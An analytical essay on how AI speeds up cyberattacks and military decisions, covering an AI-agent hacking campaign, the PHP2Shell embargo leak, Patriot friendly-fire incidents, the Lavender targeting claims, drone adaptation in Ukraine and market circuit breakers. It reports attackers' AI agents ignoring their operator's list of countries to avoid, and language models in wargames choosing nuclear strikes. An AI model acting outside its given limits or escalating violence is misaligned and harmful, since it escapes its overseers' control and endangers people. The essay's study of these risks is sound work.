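The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, about 3% of those identified. The number was low partly because of the attacker's own delays. Gaining full control took between 5 and 144 minutes at these organisations, and GreyNoise attributes gaps of several days to the attacker not following up. The attacker had also taken login credentials from 280 of the servers and could use them later, so the number may have risen since GreyNoise stopped watching.

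Ordinary defences stopped some attempts. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, blocked at least one with its firewall. GreyNoise concludes that basic security measures still matter against attackers who use AI, but one blocked attack is too little evidence to judge how often those measures work.

The attacker also had a control problem. The agents had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China and Brazil, but 20 of the 440 servers were in eight of those countries, including nine servers in South Africa. GreyNoise does not know why the agents ignored the list. At the pace of the first hour, a person checking each target's country would have had about 46 seconds per organisation.

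### PHP, October 2026

About 70% of websites run on PHP. In October 2026 its developers patched two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in.

The defenders lost a two-year head start because getting people to act on the flaw took longer than finding it. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, found one of the flaws in 2024, but the developers could not agree on a fix. In August 2026, an audit that OpenAI paid for used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026).

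The developers planned to release the patches on Thursday 22 October. On Saturday 17 October, Amazon's MadPot, a network of decoy servers that records attacks, logged an attempt to exploit the flaws. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of them or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system.

The embargo broke on 20 October. An anonymous post, leaked screenshots and a short video appeared online, and a security company then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). The developers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday.

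Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by that night. Amazon argued that the usual deadlines of 7 or 30 days for patching critical flaws are too long now that attackers act so quickly, and that organisations should measure patching time in hours.

Very few of those attempts succeeded. By 22 October, Defiant, a company that protects more than 5 million WordPress sites, had blocked over 74,000 attempts and knew of no compromised site. A week later, GreyNoise had seen at least six successful break-ins (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Another company, Dream, found 24 compromised firewalls, most of them attacked on 23 and 24 October. Over 22.6 million systems on the internet were potentially affected, according to Arghire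 (2026, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*).

The response deserves some credit, because many sites went offline while they updated and firewalls blocked a lot of traffic. But the attack was also hard to reuse. Greig reports that dozens of experts had said most targets would need a tailored exploit. The attacker behind the firewall break-ins, whom Dream believes to be Chinese, started with about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed them to 240 that suited the exploit. Dream found that this attacker had installed Claude Code and used Chinese AI models.

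In this case, the need to adapt attacks to each target limited the damage more than the attackers' speed did. Attackers could send millions of attempts in a day, but an attempt that did not fit its target achieved nothing. If AI makes attacks easy to tailor, future flaws of this kind may do more harm. An attack on a European government body, in which intruders reached password data, already showed signs that AI agents were involved, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

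The US government gave federal agencies until 29 October to install the patches, eight days after their release and at least five days after most of the firewall break-ins. Some owners could not patch at all. PHP released patches for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions. Those servers stay exposed until somebody upgrades or replaces them.

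*phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a related flaw reopened the same line of attack in November, so patching once was not enough either. By December the trade press was asking whether the whole response had been an overreaction, which is the question behind *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). The low number of break-ins does not show whether it was, because nobody knows how many there would have been if site owners had waited a month.

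### How a rumour can be enough

An embargo depends on outsiders being unable to find a flaw from vague news of it before the patch arrives. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a software maintainer who found that this is no longer true. Knowing only roughly what a flaw was about, he could use his own AI agents to find a way to exploit it before the public patch was available.

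A rumour about a flaw helps an attacker by narrowing the search. Suppose a program has 2,000 parts and an agent needs half an hour to examine each one. One agent would take 1,000 hours to search the whole program, and the attacker couldn't be sure it contained a flaw. If a rumour narrows the search to ten parts, one agent finishes in five hours and ten agents finish in half an hour. A person who needed two days per part would still take 20 working days, by which time the patch would probably be out, so rumours were less useful when people had to do the searching.

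Rumours about a flaw help defenders much less than attackers. Daubois writes that the rumours about PHP were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details, including a settings change that people shared as a fix. An attacker's agent can test a wrong guess and move on to the next, but an administrator who trusts the wrong fix stays exposed while thinking the problem is solved.

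Amazon logged the 17 October attempt three days before the public leak, so none of this explains it. The attacker may have heard something privately or found the flaws independently. Attackers also exploited flaws before they were disclosed when AI agents were not yet common. In 2021 they exploited Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging tool, before a patch was available. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes a similar case from 2025, in which Amazon's decoys recorded attempts to exploit a Citrix flaw before it was disclosed.

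The programmer Simon Willison, whom Schneier also quotes, concludes that open-source projects need new processes because someone can now turn a rumour of a flaw into an exploit before the embargo ends. Telling fewer people about the flaw in advance would make leaks less likely, but it would also leave more companies unprepared when the fix is released. Open-source projects also usually develop in public, where anyone can see a fix being written.

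### More flaws found than fixed

AI helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems searched real software for planted flaws without human help. Together they found 54 of the 70 flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11.

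A contest can score a patch as soon as it passes the tests, but in ordinary use maintainers also have to understand the patch, accept responsibility for it and release it, and then everyone else has to install it. Fixes lag far behind reports in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. Some of the reports may have been too recent for a fix, but many maintainers are volunteers in much the same position as the reviewer who receives 300 requests an hour.

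A flaw awaiting a patch is still dangerous even if the report is private. Attackers can use similar models to search the same software, and secrets can leak, as the PHP embargo shows. Finding a flaw therefore makes people safer only if the patch arrives before someone else finds the flaw too. But leaving flaws undiscovered would protect nobody once attackers have models that can find them.

Large companies can fix flaws much faster. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Customers then have to install the fixes. Microsoft bundles them, which reduces the number of installations, but a bundle that changes more code has more ways to break something.

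So far, the many newly disclosed flaws have not led to a comparable number of attacks. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported on 1 September that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) cites VulnCheck figures showing that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

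Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same, the number of exploited flaws rises as the total grows. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws lead to about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. The share may also rise later, since attackers sometimes return to a flaw months after its disclosure. But because the share is low, defenders can ignore most new flaws for a while, if they can tell which ones attackers will choose.

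### Blocking the attack before patching

Amazon's advice to patch within hours leaves little time to test the patch. Releasing it in stages limits the damage from a bad update but keeps the last machines exposed for longer. To avoid this tradeoff, Shechter proposes blocking the attack first, for example with a firewall rule, and installing the patch the following week. Shechter's company sells this service, but the method is faster than patching in some cases. In the cPanel case, rfxn's staff studied the patch on the evening of its release and updated their firewall rules that night, most of a day before the exploit became public.

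A rule like this closes the exposure window only if it covers the real flaw. PHP's developers warned against relying on such measures, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes one of them, Gina Peter Banyard, saying that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP".

Defenders can also limit the harm after a break-in. Attackers usually need to move from the first machine to others before they can do serious damage, and security firms call the time this takes "breakout time." According to CrowdStrike figures cited in Admin By Request's *Beating the 29-Minute Clock*, the average breakout time for criminal attacks fell from over four and a half hours in 2018 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds.

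An automatic response can easily beat the average. CyberExperts (2026) describes a case in which Microsoft's security software contained an attack on the company QNET in 128 seconds, before it spread to any other machine. The software disconnects the affected computer from the network, which also cuts off the person using it. Microsoft says that the isolation is temporary and that security staff can lift it. Because a false alarm only interrupts one employee's work and is easy to undo, the company can reasonably let the software act without human approval. But a 128-second response would still have been too slow in the 27-second case.

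Automatic responses with wider effects are harder to justify. RCR Wireless' *The age of AI warfare* accepts that DARPA's challenge proved AI can find and fix flaws by itself, but rates autonomous defence as having low effectiveness at present, partly because of false positives. If a program wrongly isolates a hospital's main server, instead of a laptop that only one person uses, it could do more harm than the attack.

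### Hutchins's objection

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, thinks the industry is marketing an old problem as a new one. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he rejects the claims that AI has brought attackers up to machine speed and that only AI can stop them.

Malicious programs have spread quickly and widely without using generative AI. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without help. In 1988 the Morris worm infected about 10% of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of computers infected with the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and it reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. WannaCry spread to somewhere between 3 and 16 million computers. Emotet, which spread through forged emails instead of software flaws, had infected 1.6 million by the time the authorities took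 it down in January 2021.

Hutchins also points out that language models are among the slowest forms of automation. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to reply to "hello". Criminals have no particular reason to prefer the newest technology, and most can buy ready-made tools and services that work better than what they could build with AI.

Hutchins thinks people overestimate the threat because every attack that involves AI makes the news and ordinary ones don't. Security vendors, which have products to sell, add to the hype. The press spent weeks covering PromptLock, supposedly the first AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in a real attack.

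Hutchins recommends preventive measures, all of which predate the current AI boom. *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, from flyingpenguin, lists his recommendations, which include dividing networks into separate segments, changing passwords and other credentials regularly, and quarantining infected machines automatically.

Older data on criminal attacks support this. Sophos, a security company, compared fast and slow attacks from 2022 and the first half of 2023 and found that, apart from speed, they did not differ in any significant way that would call for a change of defence. The comparison shows that speed alone does not require new defences, but it can't show the same for adaptation because few attackers had AI agents at the time.

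flyingpenguin agrees with the remedy but not with the way Hutchins reaches it. Hutchins accepts CrowdStrike's figures for breakout time and rejects the same report's figure on attackers who use AI. His evidence that few criminals use AI is his own experience of their systems, which nobody else can check. And he leaves out an amateur in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of commercial AI models. Session logs published in June 2026 document that case, so it doesn't depend on an AI company's account of its own product.

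Hutchins and flyingpenguin also disagree about cost. According to flyingpenguin, Hutchins cites a test in which each successful attack with Anthropic's Mythos model cost between $8,000 and $42,000, and says that criminals could hire people for less. flyingpenguin replies that criminals could not get Mythos at any price, and claims to have spent 75 cents using other tools to find two of the flaws that made Mythos famous. But those flaws were already public, and a search costs much less when the searcher knows there is a flaw to find.

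### Speed of spread and speed of adaptation

Hutchins is right about speed of spread, since no AI-run attack so far has spread nearly as fast as Slammer. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. In the delay equation for errors that grow by themselves, that doubling time means a correction has to arrive within about 12 seconds. No human response could have been that fast, so only measures already in place could have worked.

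Adaptation gives a different picture. The worms attacked flaws whose patches had been available for a long time.

| Attack | From patch to mass attack | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer, 2003 | About 6 months | Doubled every 8.5 seconds |
| WannaCry, 2017 | About 2 months | Millions of computers |
| PaperCut, 2026 | 5 days | 440 servers in 31 hours |

An organisation that installed every patch within 30 days would have been safe from both worms but exposed to the PaperCut campaign for 26 days. By that measure, defenders had the least time to prepare for that campaign, even though it spread more slowly than the other attacks in the table.

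The worms also could not change after release. Before WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Hutchins registered the address, which stopped the encryption on newly infected machines. The worm could not remove the check itself, so its creators would have had to release a new version. A system like the one that repaired its own bug during the PaperCut campaign might work around such a check within minutes.

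This also weakens the argument that language models are too slow. A model can take hours to write an attack program that then runs at full speed without the model, just as a trading agent can rewrite the settings of a program that trades in microseconds. The PaperCut attacker took four hours to reach one victim, then reached 11 in 26 seconds the next morning.

AI's contribution to the faster adaptation is harder to determine. Nobody timed a skilled human team on the same PaperCut flaws, and specialists can sometimes write an exploit within a day of seeing a patch. The average breakout time was also falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI seems to have had the most effect on who can do this work and how many flaws they can work on at once, as the case of the Addis Ababa amateur suggests.

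Of Hutchins's preventive measures, patching becomes less dependable as exploits arrive sooner, because defenders have less time to install a fix before an attack. Dividing a network into segments protects equally well before and after a flaw is disclosed, because it does not depend on knowing which flaw the attacker will use. An organisation that cannot patch within hours therefore gains more from limiting what a break-in can reach than from patching somewhat faster. However, segmentation can have flaws too. In October, attackers got in through the firewalls that Dream investigated, which were meant to keep them out of the networks behind.

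## Speed of decision and adaptation in war

Armed forces run two cycles at once. In the engagement cycle, they detect a target, decide whether to attack it, and fire. In the adaptation cycle, they change their weapons, software and tactics as the enemy responds. The crew of a Patriot, a US air defence system, may have only a minute to complete the engagement cycle, while its army can take a decade to learn from what went wrong.

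### Why missile defence runs automatically

A missile flying at 1.5 kilometres a second covers 90 kilometres in a minute. If ten arrive in the same minute, a crew handling them one at a time has six seconds for each. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years of work on US air defence, writes that engagements with ballistic missiles are too complex and too short for people to take part directly, and that a large salvo could overwhelm them.

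The Patriot missile system entered service in 1984 with two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are more likely. The army therefore told its first crews not to use automatic mode.

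That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley says the army was too pleased with the system after the war, and then assigned less experienced crews to it and trained them less.

### Two friendly aircraft, 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The crew queried it using IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a system that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

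The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of just the ones Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet could fit them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. US investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and fired in what they took for self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

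The British inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not have known that, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. They had also been trained to engage early and trust the system.

Commanders then ordered launchers to stay on standby so that they could check again before any shot. According to Hawley, this precaution contributed to the next accident, in April. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no real missile to intercept, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004)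 reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all taken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Agreement between three groups is a weak safeguard if the same false signal can mislead them all.

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so it shot down about one for every 20,000 flights. But those two mistakes were 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements, because there were so few enemy missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of engagements.

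Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that US units had deployed expecting heavy missile attacks. Automatic settings that are sensible in one war can therefore be reckless in another. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control.

In its immediate response, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot from firing without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can give such authorisation, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

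The lasting correction took much longer. Hawley had warned about this use of automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything. By 2017 the army had added false alarms to its training and accepted that the system could be wrong, but the training was not much longer. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

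A more recent case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to assign blame. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15s, though no one died. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers suspected a Patriot missile system, while anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Neither government had explained the cause by then, so the incident is not yet evidence about automation.

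### Twenty seconds per target

Software can also speed up the choice of targets that pose no immediate threat to the person approving the strike. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They described a program called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One claimed to spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

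At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 would be wrong, and checking each person's sex would catch only the women among them.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to *The Guardian*. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is a militant, and called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must verify each target independently and that procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm.

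Both accounts of the approval process could be true, because the reply mostly describes what the rules require, while the officer described what one person did. But they contradict each other on what the software was for. One officer's estimate also doesn't establish an average. Settling the matter would require the military's timestamped approval records.

If the claim is accurate, the reviewers hurried for a different reason than the Patriot crew did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that such hurried reviews probably came from a mix of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to produce many targets. Abraham's sources said the army usually bombed these men at home at night. No incoming missile forced a quick decision, and commanders could have allowed an hour per target if they had accepted fewer strikes.

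The early US record does not support the idea that faster targeting spares civilians, though in principle it could if analysts used the time saved to check more carefully. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the introduction of AI to US targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, since the campaign may have changed in other ways.

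### How long a drone advantage lasts

The war in Ukraine gives the best evidence on the adaptation cycle. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist quoted by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), said the cycle of new drones and new defences takes two weeks to three months. An earlier study by Oleksandra Molloy, which the retired Australian general Mick Ryan quotes in *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*, gave a range of one week to about three months. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on 38 interviews mostly about the period since mid-2024, still describes innovation cycles measured in weeks.

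These are experts' estimates, but a dated record exists for one part of one weapon, the satellite-navigation antenna on Russia's Geran attack drones. Ukraine jams the satellite signal to send the drones off course. An antenna with several elements can cancel interference from several directions, and each added element lets it resist one more source. The dates up to 2025 come from *From Shahed to Geran*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, and the last comes from Mukhina (2026), *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*.

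| Date | Most elements on a Geran antenna |
|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 4 |
| January 2025 | 8, in a circle |
| March 2025 | 16, in two rings |
| June 2025 | 16, in a square grid |
| End of 2025 | 16, in a new Russian design |
| September 2026 | 20 expected |

The changes in early 2025 came two or three months apart, which fits the experts' range, but the steps from 4 elements to 8 and from 16 to 20 each took about a year and a half. "Weeks" therefore describes the busiest periods better than the whole war.

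The time needed to adapt also depends on what has to change. A new component can reach the front in days. Ukraine shot down one Geran drone a week after workers had installed its satellite receiver. Turning an experiment into standard equipment takes longer. In November 2023 a Geran appeared with a mobile-phone modem taped to its tail, but such modems were not standard until early 2025. Redesigning the aircraft takes longest. A jet-powered version appeared in January 2024, but its frame was too weak for the higher speeds, and the redesigned models did not arrive until 2026.

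Drone radio control shows how a small change by one side can force a much larger one on the other. According to Molloy, the small drones that pilots steer through video goggles mostly used two frequencies in 2023, 868 and 915 megahertz. They later spread across a range from roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Jamming that whole range takes many more jammers, and neither side is likely to cover its whole front line. Some drones are now controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable instead of radio, which jammers cannot affect.

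Soldiers also have to learn the new methods. Ukraine had no formal speciality for drone operators when the war began. It has since created several, along with a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems.

Suppose the enemy needs twelve weeks to field a defence after first seeing a new method. An army that then takes two weeks to equip and train all its units gets ten weeks of full use, while one that takes ten weeks gets only two. Designing the method faster would not change either figure, because the enemy's twelve weeks start with the first use in combat. A trial at the front gives useful feedback, but it can also leave wreckage for the enemy to study.

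In the summer of 2026, production was the slowest part of Ukraine's response to Russia's jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine had working designs for interceptors that could catch them, but still had to refine them, mass-produce them and build the infrastructure to use them. By early December it was stopping 77.4% of the jet-powered drones, up from 50–60% in the summer, according to military figures in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). Within about half a year, Ukraine had roughly halved the share that got through, so Russia would have needed about 440 launches to get 100 drones through, up from about 220 at a 55% interception rate.

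Observers disagree about whether Russia or Ukraine adapts faster. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* cites tactical leaders who think Russia has moved slightly ahead because it records improved methods and distributes them along the whole front. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* finds that Russia innovates more slowly but deploys a design in volume once it works. Both accounts treat spreading a good idea as at least as important as inventing it.

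Engineers and soldiers did most of this adapting, while AI mainly helped drones navigate and find their targets. Ryan wants armed forces to use AI to collect and share lessons, and also to attack the enemy's ability to learn, for example by deceiving it about what works. That would lengthen the enemy's feedback delay.

### From flash crash to flash war

If automated weapons react to each other, a false alarm could start a battle that no one ordered. Paul Scharre, who helped write the first US policy on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war" in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer made a similar argument in the journal *Survival* in 2017. All three compare the risk to the stock market flash crash of 2010.

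In one scenario, two rivals place automated systems close together during a crisis. One system misreads a manoeuvre, or malfunctions, and fires. The other responds as designed, and the first treats that response as an attack. Each side has kept its system's rules secret, so neither could test beforehand how the two systems would interact. By the time leaders hear of the exchange, it has already caused casualties, which creates pressure to retaliate.

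Like the volume loop of 2010, the exchange dies out if each attack triggers fewer than one further attack on average. At an average of 0.9, one false alarm leads to a total of about ten attacks. Above 1, the exchange can grow until somebody stops it or the weapons run out. If each reaction takes five seconds and leaders need ten minutes to confer, 120 reactions can happen before they finish.

War involves the same coupling, secrecy and pressure to be fast as markets, but it is more dangerous for two reasons. No authority can pause both armies the way one exchange could pause trading for everyone who used it in 2010, and deaths cannot be reversed the way an exchange can cancel trades.

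Other differences make a runaway less likely. Trading programs interact constantly and have standing permission to trade, whereas most weapons are not permitted to fire on their own. Missiles take time to arrive, and a Patriot operator can destroy an interceptor in flight. Missile stocks are also limited. Most importantly, political leaders can decide to stop before a clash becomes a war. When Turkey shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border in 2015, Russia responded with economic sanctions.

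People can also recognise that an alarm makes no sense. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated five incoming US missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. A program would have needed a rule written in advance to dismiss the alarm for that reason.

No flash war has happened, but something faintly similar occurred during the invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board also describes a US aircraft that attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Patriot batteries and US aircraft had now each misidentified the other, but the errors did not set off a chain reaction.

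### Evidence from wargames

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, tested the idea with a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020). Players directed the forces of countries in East Asia in a future where AI and autonomous systems were widespread. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, much as a government might mobilise troops. The combination is worrying because the signal itself removes the time the other side has to respond. But people wrote the scenario and judged the outcomes, so the game shows that a flash war is plausible but not how likely it is.

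Later experiments had language models make the decisions. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight simulated nations, all run by the same model, choose from 27 actions over 14 turns. They tested five models in three scenarios, and all five showed some escalation that was hard to predict. In a few runs, the simulated nations used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and differed from the experts in many individual choices.

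In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose to give in, though some reduced the violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

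These experiments measure judgement rather than speed. The models took turns and had as long as they needed, so none of the escalation resulted from leaders being too slow to intervene. A model may also use nuclear weapons more readily in a game than in a crisis it believed was real. The effect of the deadline is the most relevant result, since it suggests that time pressure could both worsen a model's choices and leave people less time to correct them.

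### Necessity, brittleness and illusion

Those who consider speed necessary argue that an army that waits for human decisions loses to one that does not. Kasapoglu, of the Hudson Institute, uses "hyperwar" to mean conflict in which AI, sensors and autonomous systems compress Boyd's loop to machine speed. The argument is convincing for an incoming missile, which the defender cannot delay, but much less so for a list of people to bomb in their homes. Ukraine's experience with jet-powered drones over the summer also suggests that an army can decide quickly and still fall behind because it builds the right interceptor too late.

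Hawley argues that speed makes weapons brittle, meaning that they fail in unusual or ambiguous situations. He still thinks automation is necessary against a mass missile attack, but he worries about a "dangerous middle ground" in which people must still step in but have too little practice or attention to do so well. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

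Hill and Gerras (2026), professors at the US Army War College writing in a personal capacity, argue that human control becomes an illusion at machine speed. As sensors and drones multiply, decisions arrive faster than people can make them, and people cannot slow the pace. They improvise by approving recommendations in bundles, deferring to the machine, or changing its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. The organisation still reports that a human is in the loop even though the machine is making the decisions.

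Hill and Gerras think lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable, and they do not conclude that armies should slow down. They suggest that an AI designed to reduce human risk might choose more compassionately than a hurried person. The improvisations they predict are believable, and they quote the officer who spent 20 seconds per target as an example. But that case does not fit their premise, because commanders in Gaza controlled the pace of their decisions. Their argument is strongest for a fight between two armies of drones, where each side can exploit the other's delays.

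### US policy

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before the battle, when deciding where to switch a system on and what it may attack. This is compatible with officials' frequent statement that a human is always responsible for the use of force.

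The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve some of them before development and again before use. It exempts several kinds, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The same reasoning applies to Patriot's role against missiles. The directive was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cited it.

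Policy has shifted towards speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy stating that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. It also told officials to write contracts that allow any lawful use of a company's models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons, which it considered too unreliable, or in mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth responded by moving to label the company a supply chain risk, according to New Lines Magazine. The dispute was about whether a supplier can set limits stricter than the law, and it left the strategy unchanged.

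The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under the directive. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.

The rule for nuclear weapons is firmer. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The agreement doesn't cover the conventional systems where a flash war would probably begin, or the warning systems a president would rely on to know what was happening.

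## Circuit breakers, kill switches and staged releases

Stock exchanges control runaway trading with circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt or slow activity when it crosses a set limit. A kill switch, which a person or a program can trigger, stops a system entirely. Both limit the harm from a fast system without anyone having to follow its every step. How well they work depends on details people must settle in advance.

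### Parts of a brake

A brake measures something, compares the result with a threshold, and pauses activity. A person or system also needs the authority to trigger it. US share markets have a market-wide halt, which stops trading in all shares, and price bands, which can stop trading in a single share. The rules for the halt in the table come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), and those for the bands come from the LULD Operating Committee, which runs the Limit Up-Limit Down scheme.

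| | Market-wide halt | Single-stock price band |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Fall in the S&P 500 index since the previous day's close, every second | Distance from the share's average price over the past five minutes |
| Threshold | 7%, 13% or 20% | 5% for large companies and some funds, 10% for most others; wider for very cheap shares |
| Trigger | A program, as soon as the index crosses the threshold | The share's home exchange, if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
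| Length | 15 minutes at 7% or 13%; the rest of the day at 20% | Five minutes, which the exchange can extend to ten |
| Restart | An auction in each share | An auction in that share |

The price bands respond to the speed of a fall. A share that loses 4% every five minutes loses 39% in an hour, but it may never reach its 5% band because the average falls along with the price. The market-wide halt responds to the total fall since the day before. A slow slide in the whole market would trigger it, but a 6% plunge in two seconds would not.

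Even the unit of the threshold matters. After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges set their first thresholds in points of the Dow Jones index. The lower one, 250 points, was a 12% fall in 1988, but it became a smaller percentage as the index rose. The exchanges raised the lower threshold to 350 points in early 1997, but that was only a 4.5% fall when it halted the market that October. The Dow fell another 200 points within 24 minutes of reopening, and a second threshold closed the market for the day.

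The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds, the lowest of which was 10%. In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9%, too little to trigger a halt. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the plunge began at 2:32. The current levels date from 2012.

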